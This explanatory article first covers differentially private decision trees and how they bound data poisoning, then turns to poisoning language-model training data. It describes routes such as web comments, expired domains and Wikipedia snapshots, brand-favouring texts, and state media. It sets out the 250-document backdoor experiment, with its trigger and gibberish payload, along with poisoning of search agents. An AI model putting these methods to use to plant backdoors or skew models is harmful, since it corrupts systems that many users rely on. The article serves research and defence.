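A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If training produces a certain tree 20 per cent of the time, removing any one patient's record leaves that chance between 18.1 and 22.1 per cent. Someone who sees the finished tree can therefore learn very little about whether that patient was in the data.

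Differential privacy is a strict form of algorithmic stability, since it must hold for every training set, every record and every possible tree. An ordinary tree learner can't satisfy it because the learner is deterministic. When one record changes a split, the probability of the old tree drops from 1 to 0, and no finite factor can bound that change. Randomness also makes stability meaningful when a tree predicts only class labels, because the average loss over many runs can change gradually even though the loss in a single run is 0 or 1.

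Under ε-differential privacy, altering one training record multiplies the probability of producing any given tree by at most e^ε. Applying this bound once for each of the k records an attacker alters shows that the probability grows by a factor of at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and ten altered records, that factor is e, or about 2.7.

### Where the noise enters

A tree learner uses the data to choose splits and to label leaves, and PrivaTree randomises both:

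1. Divide the range of each numerical feature into ten equal bins, using publicly known limits such as 0 to 120 for age.
2. At each node, count the labels in every bin and calculate the Gini impurity of a split at each boundary between bins.
3. Choose one of these splits at random, favouring those with low impurity.
4. At a preset depth, choose each leaf's label at random, favouring the majority.

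The bins are needed because an ordinary threshold lies midway between two data points and so reveals information about them. They also reduce the number of candidate splits, which makes a random choice more likely to be a good one. The first algorithms for private trees calculated a separate noisy score for each feature, and *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity* (2025) explains that this used the privacy budget inefficiently. Later algorithms made a single random selection among all the features.

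PrivaTree makes selections by permute-and-flip, which considers the options in random order and accepts each with a probability that depends on how far it falls short of the best. For a leaf label that is g votes behind, this probability is e^(−gε′/2), where ε′ is the part of ε set aside for leaves. In the earlier leaf with 12 yes and 9 no, if ε′ is 0.05, the label no has a 93 per cent chance of being accepted when it comes up first, so the leaf predicts no 46 per cent of the time. Removing one yes raises this only to 48 per cent. The label is hard to manipulate because it is already nearly random. By contrast, a leaf with 1,200 yes and 900 no gets the wrong label only about three times in 10,000.

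The total ε is called the privacy budget. Each record passes through one node at each of the tree's d levels and ends in one leaf, so the amounts spent on it add up:

ε = d · ε_node + ε_leaf

Nodes on the same level hold different records, so each can use the full privacy budget for that level. PrivaTree calculates how much of the total budget the leaves need to keep the expected loss of accuracy from wrong leaf labels below one percentage point. It gives them that amount or half the budget, whichever is smaller, and divides the rest equally among the levels of splits.

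For two labels and a depth of 4, the leaves need a privacy budget of about 589/n, where n is the number of training records. With a total budget of ε = 0.1 and 10,000 records, this is more than half the total, so the leaves get half (0.05) and each level of splits gets 0.0125. With 100,000 records, the leaves need only 0.006, so each level of splits gets almost twice as much.

### From privacy to a limit on poisoning

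The expected error of a private learner is the average error of the trees it could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Altering k records multiplies each probability by at most e^(kε), and an error is never negative, so

expected error after poisoning ≤ e^(kε) × expected error before

If the expected error is 10 per cent and ε = 0.1, ten alterations can raise it to at most 27 per cent. The same reasoning also works for accuracy, which can't fall below e^(−kε) times its original value. Vos and colleagues use this second version, which is much looser here:

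| Records altered | Highest expected error, from the error version | Highest expected error, from the accuracy version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 19% |
| 5 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 27% | 67% |
| 16 | 50% | 82% |
| 20 | 74% | 88% |
| 24 | no limit | 92% |

When two labels are equally common, tossing a coin gives an error of 50 per cent. The error version exceeds that at 17 alterations and reaches 100 per cent at 24. The accuracy version never quite reaches 100 per cent, but at 24 alterations neither version is of much use.

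Ma and colleagues count each record that the attacker adds, deletes or edits as one alteration. But Vos and colleagues use a definition in which two training sets are neighbours if one has a single extra record, so replacing a record or flipping its label counts as two alterations. Ten flipped labels could therefore raise the expected error in the example to 74 per cent.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. To multiply the expected error by five, an attacker needs at least 17 alterations when ε = 0.1 and at least 161 when ε = 0.01, whether the dataset has a thousand records or a million. More data helps only indirectly, by making it possible to train an accurate tree with a smaller ε.

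### One training run and the average

The bound applies to an average over the learner's random choices. An owner usually trains and keeps only one tree, which may be much worse than the average. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the training data and the algorithm, but not if the attacker can predict the random numbers, because PrivaTree would then be an ordinary deterministic learner to that attacker.

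Differential privacy gives individual predictions some protection, although Vos and colleagues write that it protects overall measures such as accuracy, while certificates from votes protect individual predictions. S in the definition can be any collection of trees, including all those that wrongly reject a particular loan applicant. If 5 per cent of training runs produce such a tree, at most 13.6 per cent will do so after ten alterations, even if the attacker is targeting that applicant. This guarantee is weaker than pointwise robustness, because the one tree that the bank uses may be among the 13.6 per cent.

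### The cost in accuracy

Vos and colleagues compared depth-4 trees on 29 two-label datasets. With ε = 0.1, PrivaTree was 64.9 per cent accurate on average, while ordinary trees were 76.2 per cent accurate. An earlier method, BDPT, scored 57.2 per cent, although it protects numerical values less strictly. DiffPrivLib, IBM's privacy library, scored 60.0 per cent. It chooses splits without using the data and applies the whole privacy budget to the leaves.

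The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Ordinary tree | PrivaTree, ε = 1 | PrivaTree, ε = 0.1 | PrivaTree, ε = 0.01 | DiffPrivLib, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 566,602 | 74.0% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 53.1% |
| Adult | 45,222 | 84.0% | 82.2% | 78.2% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Pol | 10,082 | 92.9% | 88.3% | 57.8% | 53.7% | 56.9% |
| Vote | 232 | 94.4% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 68.9% | 85.4% |

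Differential privacy barely reduces accuracy on Covertype, where one record in half a million has little effect anyway. On Adult with ε = 0.01, the tree is no more accurate than always predicting the more common label, which is right 75.2 per cent of the time. On a dataset as small as Vote, using the whole privacy budget on the leaves works better.

A small ε also strengthens the poisoning guarantee, but it lowers the tree's accuracy. Vos and colleagues calculated guaranteed accuracy for 16 datasets on which guessing is right half the time. With ε = 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, guaranteed accuracy was above 50 per cent on only three of them. The highest was 52.9 per cent, on the MagicTelescope dataset, where the tree was 58.5 per cent accurate without poisoning. Raising ε to 0.1 increased accuracy without poisoning to 65.4 per cent but cut guaranteed accuracy to 24.1 per cent.

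On Covertype, 0.1 per cent of the training data is about 450 records, and even with ε = 0.01 the guaranteed accuracy was only 0.8 per cent. Privacy reduces accuracy least on this dataset, but it gives almost no protection there against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data.

With ε = 0.01 and 0.1 per cent poisoning, PrivaTree's guarantees were higher than those of private logistic regression on 11 of the 16 datasets and lower on four. A vote among 1,000 trees trained on separate parts of the data gave much stronger guarantees, but people can't read 1,000 trees the way they can read one, and the vote doesn't protect privacy.

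### A backdoor from one image

Vos and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack on 11,200 training images of handwritten zeros and ones. The attacker copied some zeros, added a small pattern to the bottom-right corner and labelled the copies as ones. Poisoning 0.01 per cent of the training set, or about one image, made an ordinary tree of depth 4 classify nearly all marked zeros as ones. With PrivaTree, the attack's average success rate stayed below 20 per cent, even with 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

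The likely reason is that an ordinary tree can give a single odd image its own leaf, where every marked zero then ends up. PrivaTree's random selection hardly favours a split that separates one image from thousands. But PrivaTree was also less accurate on clean images, at 95.1 per cent with ε = 0.1 and 77.7 per cent with ε = 0.01, compared with 99.6 per cent for the ordinary tree. A tree that is wrong so often probably misclassifies some marked zeros as ones even without a backdoor.

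The guarantee is much weaker than this result. Under the bound by Vos and colleagues, the attack's failure rate can't fall below e^(−kε) times its value without poisoning. With k = 112 poisoned images, the bound doesn't rule out a success rate of 67 per cent for ε = 0.01, or almost 100 per cent for ε = 0.1.

When only a few images are poisoned, applying the factor to the trigger's success rate instead gives a tighter bound. If the trigger fools trees trained on clean data 1 per cent of the time and ε = 0.1, ten poisoned images can raise that rate to at most 2.7 per cent under this bound, compared with 64 per cent under the published one. Neither bound helps much with 112 poisoned images.

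The attack was also a standard one, not designed to defeat a private tree. Ma and colleagues designed attacks for two other kinds of private learner. They chose which records to change, then adjusted them by gradient steps. These attacks worked once the attacker could change enough records, but they did less damage than the theory allows. It isn't clear whether better attacks or better bounds would close that gap.

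### Errors in the privacy proofs

All these bounds require the learner to be differentially private, which is easy to get wrong. In *Lumberjack*, Lebeda, Erb and colleagues (2026) found privacy problems in more than ten papers on private trees and forests, including the PrivaTree paper. The version of PrivaTree they criticise stops splitting when all the labels at a node agree. Adding one record with the other label makes the algorithm split that node, so the probability of getting the old tree falls to zero.

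That version of *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* also added noise to a histogram for each feature but counted them all as a single use of the privacy budget. Each person appears in every feature's histogram, so the true privacy loss was higher. A revised version removes both problems, and its trees are less accurate. The earlier version had reported accuracies of 98.7 per cent with ε = 0.1 and 97.4 per cent with ε = 0.01 on the zeros and ones.

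PrivaTree still seems to have one problem. A single record matters more at a small node, so the choice of split there needs more randomness. PrivaTree makes a noisy estimate of the number of records at the node but treats it as exact. With a privacy budget of 0.0125 for each level of splits, the estimate is typically off by about 160 records, and if it is too high, the choice is not random enough. Lebeda and colleagues criticise a 2015 private forest for a similar mistake. The general theorem is unaffected, but PrivaTree's own guarantees are not strictly proved until someone corrects this.

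A forest has to split its privacy budget, ε, among its trees. According to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a common approach is to divide it equally, so with a total ε of 0.1, each of 50 trees gets only 0.002. Boosted trees are even harder to train privately because they are trained sequentially.

Lumberjack, a forest proposed by Lebeda and colleagues, chooses its splits at random and uses most of its privacy budget to decide where to stop splitting, keeping only splits at nodes with enough records. It was more accurate than earlier private forests on all five test datasets, with ε between 0.5 and 8. These values may be acceptable for privacy, but they give little protection against poisoning. Under the privacy guarantee, four added records could raise the expected error from 10 per cent to 74 per cent when ε = 0.5, and the factor by which a single record could multiply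 the error is limited only to almost 3,000 when ε = 8.

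## Web comments as a route into language models' training data

The tree learners in the earlier sections used at most a few million records, usually from a source the owner could name. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from trillions of words, most of them from web pages that strangers wrote. Some of these pages have a comment section, where people who don't run the site can add text.

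### From web page to training text

Developers turn web pages into training text in three steps. A crawler, a program that follows links, downloads the pages. An extraction program then removes menus, code and other clutter, leaving the readable text. Finally, filters discard pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or seem badly written. Many developers skip the first step and start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. FineWeb, a dataset made from Common Crawl, contains over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026).

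A web crawl contains too much text for anyone to read, and automatic checks have little basis for detecting poisoned text. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that the web has no trusted original to compare a crawl against and no editor to review changes. A page can also change completely between two crawls for innocent reasons. A developer could accept only information that many sites repeat, but an attacker could respond by altering more sites.

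### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini and colleagues had earlier shown that outsiders can alter such data. They began with image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and the next owner can put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

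They served no images from those domains. To measure the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the data, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

The second weakness was in Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its published snapshots instead of crawling the site. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on the page when Wikipedia copied it. Carlini and colleagues used past edits and snapshot times to estimate that well-timed edits could have reached the snapshot for 6.5 per cent of English articles. In other languages the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent. They made no edits themselves, and their estimates do not account for the limits and bans that would probably stop anyone from editing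 on that scale.

A search of two of the image datasets found no sign that anyone had already used expired domains this way. Six datasets have since published a hash of each image, which lets a download program reject any file that has changed. The check also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, the paper recommends copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it can include moderators' corrections.

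### Following a comment through the filters

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset used for the Olmo language models. Ordinary web pages supply most of the rest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how often text in the public comment sections of such pages would survive into a training set.

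The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They replaced real comments in their stored copies with question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction program and filters used for Dolma 3. The last column of this table applies the reported rates to the whole sample.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
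|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | about 6,200 |
| Inserted text survives extraction | 71.9% | about 4,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | about 1,300 |
| Page is in English | 40.4% | about 520 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 240 |

The three filters together keep 5.5 per cent of the pages that reach them, so the overall estimate is

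0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 per cent of all crawled pages. (The paper's introduction says 0.15 per cent.) Of the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted, about 4 per cent reached the end.

The filters assess whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on whether its page survives. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. Removing duplicate pages made no difference, presumably because sharing a comment doesn't make two pages duplicates.

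Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but the comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of pages before filtering and the second is a share of documents after it. Reaching 0.13 per cent would also require an attacker to post on every page with comments. Few attackers would need that many pages, given an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor.

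The estimate may be too high for other reasons. To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on private copies of common blog software. A stored page doesn't show whether the server blocks bots or holds comments for a moderator. In a separate count in the paper, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If only those pages were open to an attacker, the estimate would fall to about 0.03 per cent. (That count includes more pages with comments than the main sample has pages in total, so it must come from different data.) The study also tested only one set of filters, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

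Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the filters. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65 per cent of the pages, but strings of random characters survived in only about 1 per cent. When a harmful answer came with a trigger, the answer survived 70 per cent of the time and the trigger 7 per cent. Rewriting may therefore disrupt many backdoors, which depend on an exact trigger, but it gives much less protection against a plainly worded false claim.

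### Why advertisements failed as a route

Advertising networks also let outsiders put text on a huge number of sites they don't own, but Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't reach the training data. Common Crawl saves the code that a server sends without running the scripts that fetch the advertisements. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages, 93 per cent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

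Some crawlers do run the scripts, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most advertising slots then filled, but 76 per cent of them displayed the advertisement in a separate frame, which browsers isolate for security so that the surrounding page can't read its contents. About 6 per cent of the slots added text to the page, but advertisers had written none of it. Two-thirds of this text was Google's suggested search topics, and the rest was stray code.

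### Brand preferences before and after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such text would change a model trained on it. They wrote short texts favouring one brand in each of three pairs: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on web text from Dolma 3, mixing in 40 of these texts for each experiment. The poison made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens.

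To score a model, they gave it 20 new questions for each pair of brands, each with two answers that were identical except for swapped brand names. The score is how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's brand. Models trained on clean data scored between 51 and 57 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score of the base model, which has only learned to predict text. It also shows the effect after instruction tuning, the further training on example conversations that turns a base model into an assistant. The tuning data contained no poison.

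| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | Tuned model, 0.001% poison | Tuned model, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest rate, the poison shifted base models of every size by about 20 points. Instruction tuning removed most of this shift, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it, while in the largest it fell from 19.0 to 2.6 points. With so few test questions, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. Texts without question-and-answer labels, which would be harder to spot in a comment section, shifted base models about as much. After tuning, they had no measurable effect on the two largest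 models.

At the lowest rate, the effect on base models grew with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. One likely reason is that Graf and colleagues trained larger models on proportionally more text. The largest model saw 20 times as many tokens as the smallest, so the same percentage of poison meant 20 times as many copies of each text.

The highest rate, 0.1 per cent of the words in the training set, would be hard to reach with comments alone. If pages average 1,000 words, a 37.5-word comment would have to appear on nearly 3 per cent of them. The lowest rate would require a comment on about one page in 3,700. The experiment also repeated the same 40 texts, each roughly 25,000 times for the largest model at the highest rate. A filter that looked for repeated passages instead of repeated pages might catch these repeats.

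### Filtering comments and blocking sources

Graf and colleagues propose several countermeasures but test none of them. Developers could remove comments during extraction or filter them separately from the main text. Removing them would discard little of a news site's content but almost all of a forum's. Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag newly added comments. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post and use moderation tools. The blog software WordPress ran on 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so better protection there would cover most of them.

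Developers can also block untrustworthy sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose training data excludes websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. This network of more than 190 pro-Russian sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to attract human readers.

A blocklist works only while the material stays on the listed sites. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the supporting results, because such results also appeared on mainstream sites. Language models that read each page did better, but the best reached an F1 score of only 0.73.

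### Documented effects on training

A planted page can change a chatbot's answer without entering its training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Poisoned training text changes the model, and the effect lasts until someone trains the model further or replaces it. A page found by a search is part of the model's input, and it can affect answers within hours but only while the search still returns it. Press reports often call both data poisoning, but only changes to the training data fit the definition used for decision trees.

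The 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 describes one of the clearest cases of an effect on training, which was accidental. An early version of the model sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from Anthropic's own safety experiments. About 150,000 public transcripts of those experiments had entered the training data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. The model mentioned such details mostly when a prompt used the experiments' unusual format for private reasoning or asked about animal welfare, so the format acted much like a backdoor trigger.

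Further training on the same prompts with normal answers removed most of this behaviour. Anthropic's small follow-up experiments suggested that the transcripts were very unlikely to have affected the model more broadly. The company now adds a machine-readable marker to the transcripts it publishes so developers can exclude them.

The evidence on government-controlled news covers far more text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of those searched, and in up to 24 per cent of the documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites,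 so a blocklist of those sites would have missed most of them.

To test the effect, they further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on scripted news, then gave it ordinary instruction tuning in English. After 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The effect outlasted instruction tuning, unlike most of the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models. This may be because the original model had seen little Chinese and the tuning was in English.

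The evidence for commercial models is indirect because their training data is secret. Several could complete distinctive phrases from state media 3 to 10 per cent of the time, which suggests they had trained on those phrases. Messing, a co-author, later found substantially higher rates in newer models. Waight and colleagues also report that, in a blind comparison on the project's website, people rated a model's answer in Chinese as more favourable to China than its answer in English in 75 per cent of cases. Chinese text in general may be more favourable to China, so this comparison alone can't show that state media caused the difference. Waight and colleagues liken the process to data poisoning but note that it can happen without anyone intending it.

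Removing pages also changes what a model learns. Li and colleagues found that, among state-funded news pages in English crawls, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The latest part of that rise occurred mainly because independent broadcasters had begun to block crawlers. State-funded news made up only about 0.2 per cent of English pages in 2025, but 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages. Graf and colleagues expect poisoning to be easier in languages with little text online.

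### Documented effects on live search

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature falsely told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database. The story came from a Reddit group of about 45,000 subscribers who post absurd news to mislead AI models, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Live search explains the error much better than poisoned training data does, because the answer cited web pages about an event supposedly only weeks old. However, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), attributes the error to poisoned training data.

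Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is far too soon for a new model to have trained on it, so this case also suggests that the chatbots found the text through search.

404 Media's *How Brands Use Reddit to Poison AI Search* describes marketing firms that manipulate Reddit discussions so that AI search will mention their clients. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested similar manipulation on AI agents that search the web and write reports. They altered the search results on their own computers and posted nothing online. When an agent received a result with as few as 13 added words, 38 to 51 per cent of its reports mentioned the product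 or business those words promoted. Ignoring all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. After news coverage of the study, several online communities told Zhang and colleagues that they had been targeted with similar material.

In one well-known case, published accounts don't establish whether false information reached a model through its training data. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Two blog posts about it appeared in March 2024 and two fake research papers followed in April and May, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine reports that ChatGPT could later suggest the condition to people who described sore, itchy eyes. Enough time had passed for the papers to enter a training set, but a web search could also have found them. Testing the same model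 with search turned off would help distinguish the two explanations.

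## How many poisoned documents it takes to alter a language model

An attacker can plant text on the web in the hope that it reaches a model's training data. Researchers used to measure how much poisoned text an attack needs as a share of that data. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the text a base model learns from, let three out of four attacks persist through later training. For the simplest attack, 0.001 per cent was enough. If attacks always need a fixed share, they get harder as datasets grow.

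In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners published an experiment testing whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to alter the model at every size they tested.

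### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each learned from about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model had 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained separate models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

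Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that has learned the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears in its input, then produces gibberish. An attacker could put the trigger on a website to make chatbots with the backdoor useless when they read the page. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a base model, without first training it to follow instructions.

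Their measure was perplexity. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of the N tokens it writes, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 50 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had chosen each token from 50 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse and the attack counted as a success.

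With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 for every model size, while the attack failed at every size with 100. In Anthropic's published charts, the models began producing gibberish 20 to 25 per cent of the way through training with 500 poisoned documents, and 45 to 75 per cent of the way through with 250. In both cases, they had seen roughly 100 to 190 poisoned documents by then.

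Larger models learn more from each example, which might have hidden any dilution of the poison by their extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data help to rule this out, because the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The number of documents needed varied somewhat with model size. With 250 documents, this smallest model learned the backdoor last, and its perplexity rose by only about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others.

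### Why clean text does not dilute the attack

A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence about what should follow it. The hypothetical malware detector described earlier has the same weakness. Its ten poisoned files had a value V that no ordinary file had, so they formed their own leaf. Doubling the number of ordinary files would cut the poisoned share by almost half but add no ordinary files to that leaf. The backdoor would still work, because splitting on V would still lower the Gini score by about 19.

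Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without those instructions, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others.

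They found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then made the classifier read 9.8 per cent of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the planted behaviour. In an invented version, the task feature has a value of 3 and the trigger feature a value of 1, and the model predicts

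y = 3 · w_task + w_trigger

where y is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if not. Every poisoned example has y = 1. Many pairs of weights fit this, and a learner that prefers small weights chooses 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger. The trigger alone then produces only a tenth of the behaviour. Clean examples of the same task have no trigger and y = 0. They push the task's weight to 0 and the trigger's weight to 1.

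The effect requires clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones, so random web pages may not produce it. It also requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. But a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### Spacing, a second language and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tried a second behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point, adding passages that switched from English to German after a three-word trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had trained on.

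Spacing had a smaller effect. A model learns in steps, adjusting its parameters after each batch of text, and the attack needed more poisoned passages when many of them fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to train on poisoned text in a certain number of separate steps. When batches were made up entirely of poisoned text, the attack took four batches, or about 4,100 passages, whether Pythia had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

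Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the data could make that page longer. The results on spacing suggest that one very long page might work less well than many short ones if its text ends up in only a few batches.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. For the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With b poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the success rate was roughly

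(2/n)^(0.9ᵇ)

The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate therefore grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by about 17 per cent for a success rate of 80 per cent. (The formula underestimates the numbers themselves, probably because its constants are rounded, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit as well.)

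The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Multiplying the learning rate by 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

### A budget stated as a share of the data

A poisoning budget stated as a fraction of a training set converts directly into a number of documents, but the same fraction means more documents as the dataset grows. This table uses the average length of the poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens. The last row uses the size of FineWeb, a dataset on which nobody has repeated the experiment.

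| Training tokens | Model size | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.001% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 600 million | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 40 billion | 2 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 140 billion | 7 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 260 billion | 13 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |
| 15 trillion | – | 0.000003% | about 89,000 |

A guarantee against poisoning of 0.001 per cent of the data would rule out the 250-document attack on the two larger models but not on the two smaller ones. The same percentage covers more documents as the dataset grows, so the guarantee becomes stronger and probably harder to prove.

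By contrast, a finding that attackers need 0.001 per cent of the data overstates how many documents they need to attack large models. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it implies six times the 250 documents that were enough. If 250 documents are also enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it implies more than 350 times that number.

A count is the better measure when each document takes the attacker some effort, but a fraction may be better when an attacker can place more documents in a larger crawl, for example if automated comments get through on a fixed share of pages. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 documents into the training data would require posting on 100,000 to a million pages. However, their test comments were very short, so 250 of them might not have the same effect as the 250 much longer documents did.

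A fraction also suits attacks that make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with various shares ε of poisoned text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It was roughly

C · εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues prove that a is normally 2 if the loss changes smoothly with ε, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but important examples in the data. Without a trigger to set it apart, poisoned text competes with clean text over the same inputs, so more clean text does dilute it. The theorem on standard tree learners also concerns average error, and it too states the tolerated corruption as a fraction.

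### Whether later training removes the backdoor

One objection to the 250-document result is that developers train a base model further before releasing it, and the main experiment stopped before that stage. Souly and colleagues tested later training on their other two backdoors, but not on the gibberish one. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor. It also stopped Pythia from reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so a tester would be less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

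Fine-tuning Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers removed the backdoor almost completely. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not think to include it.

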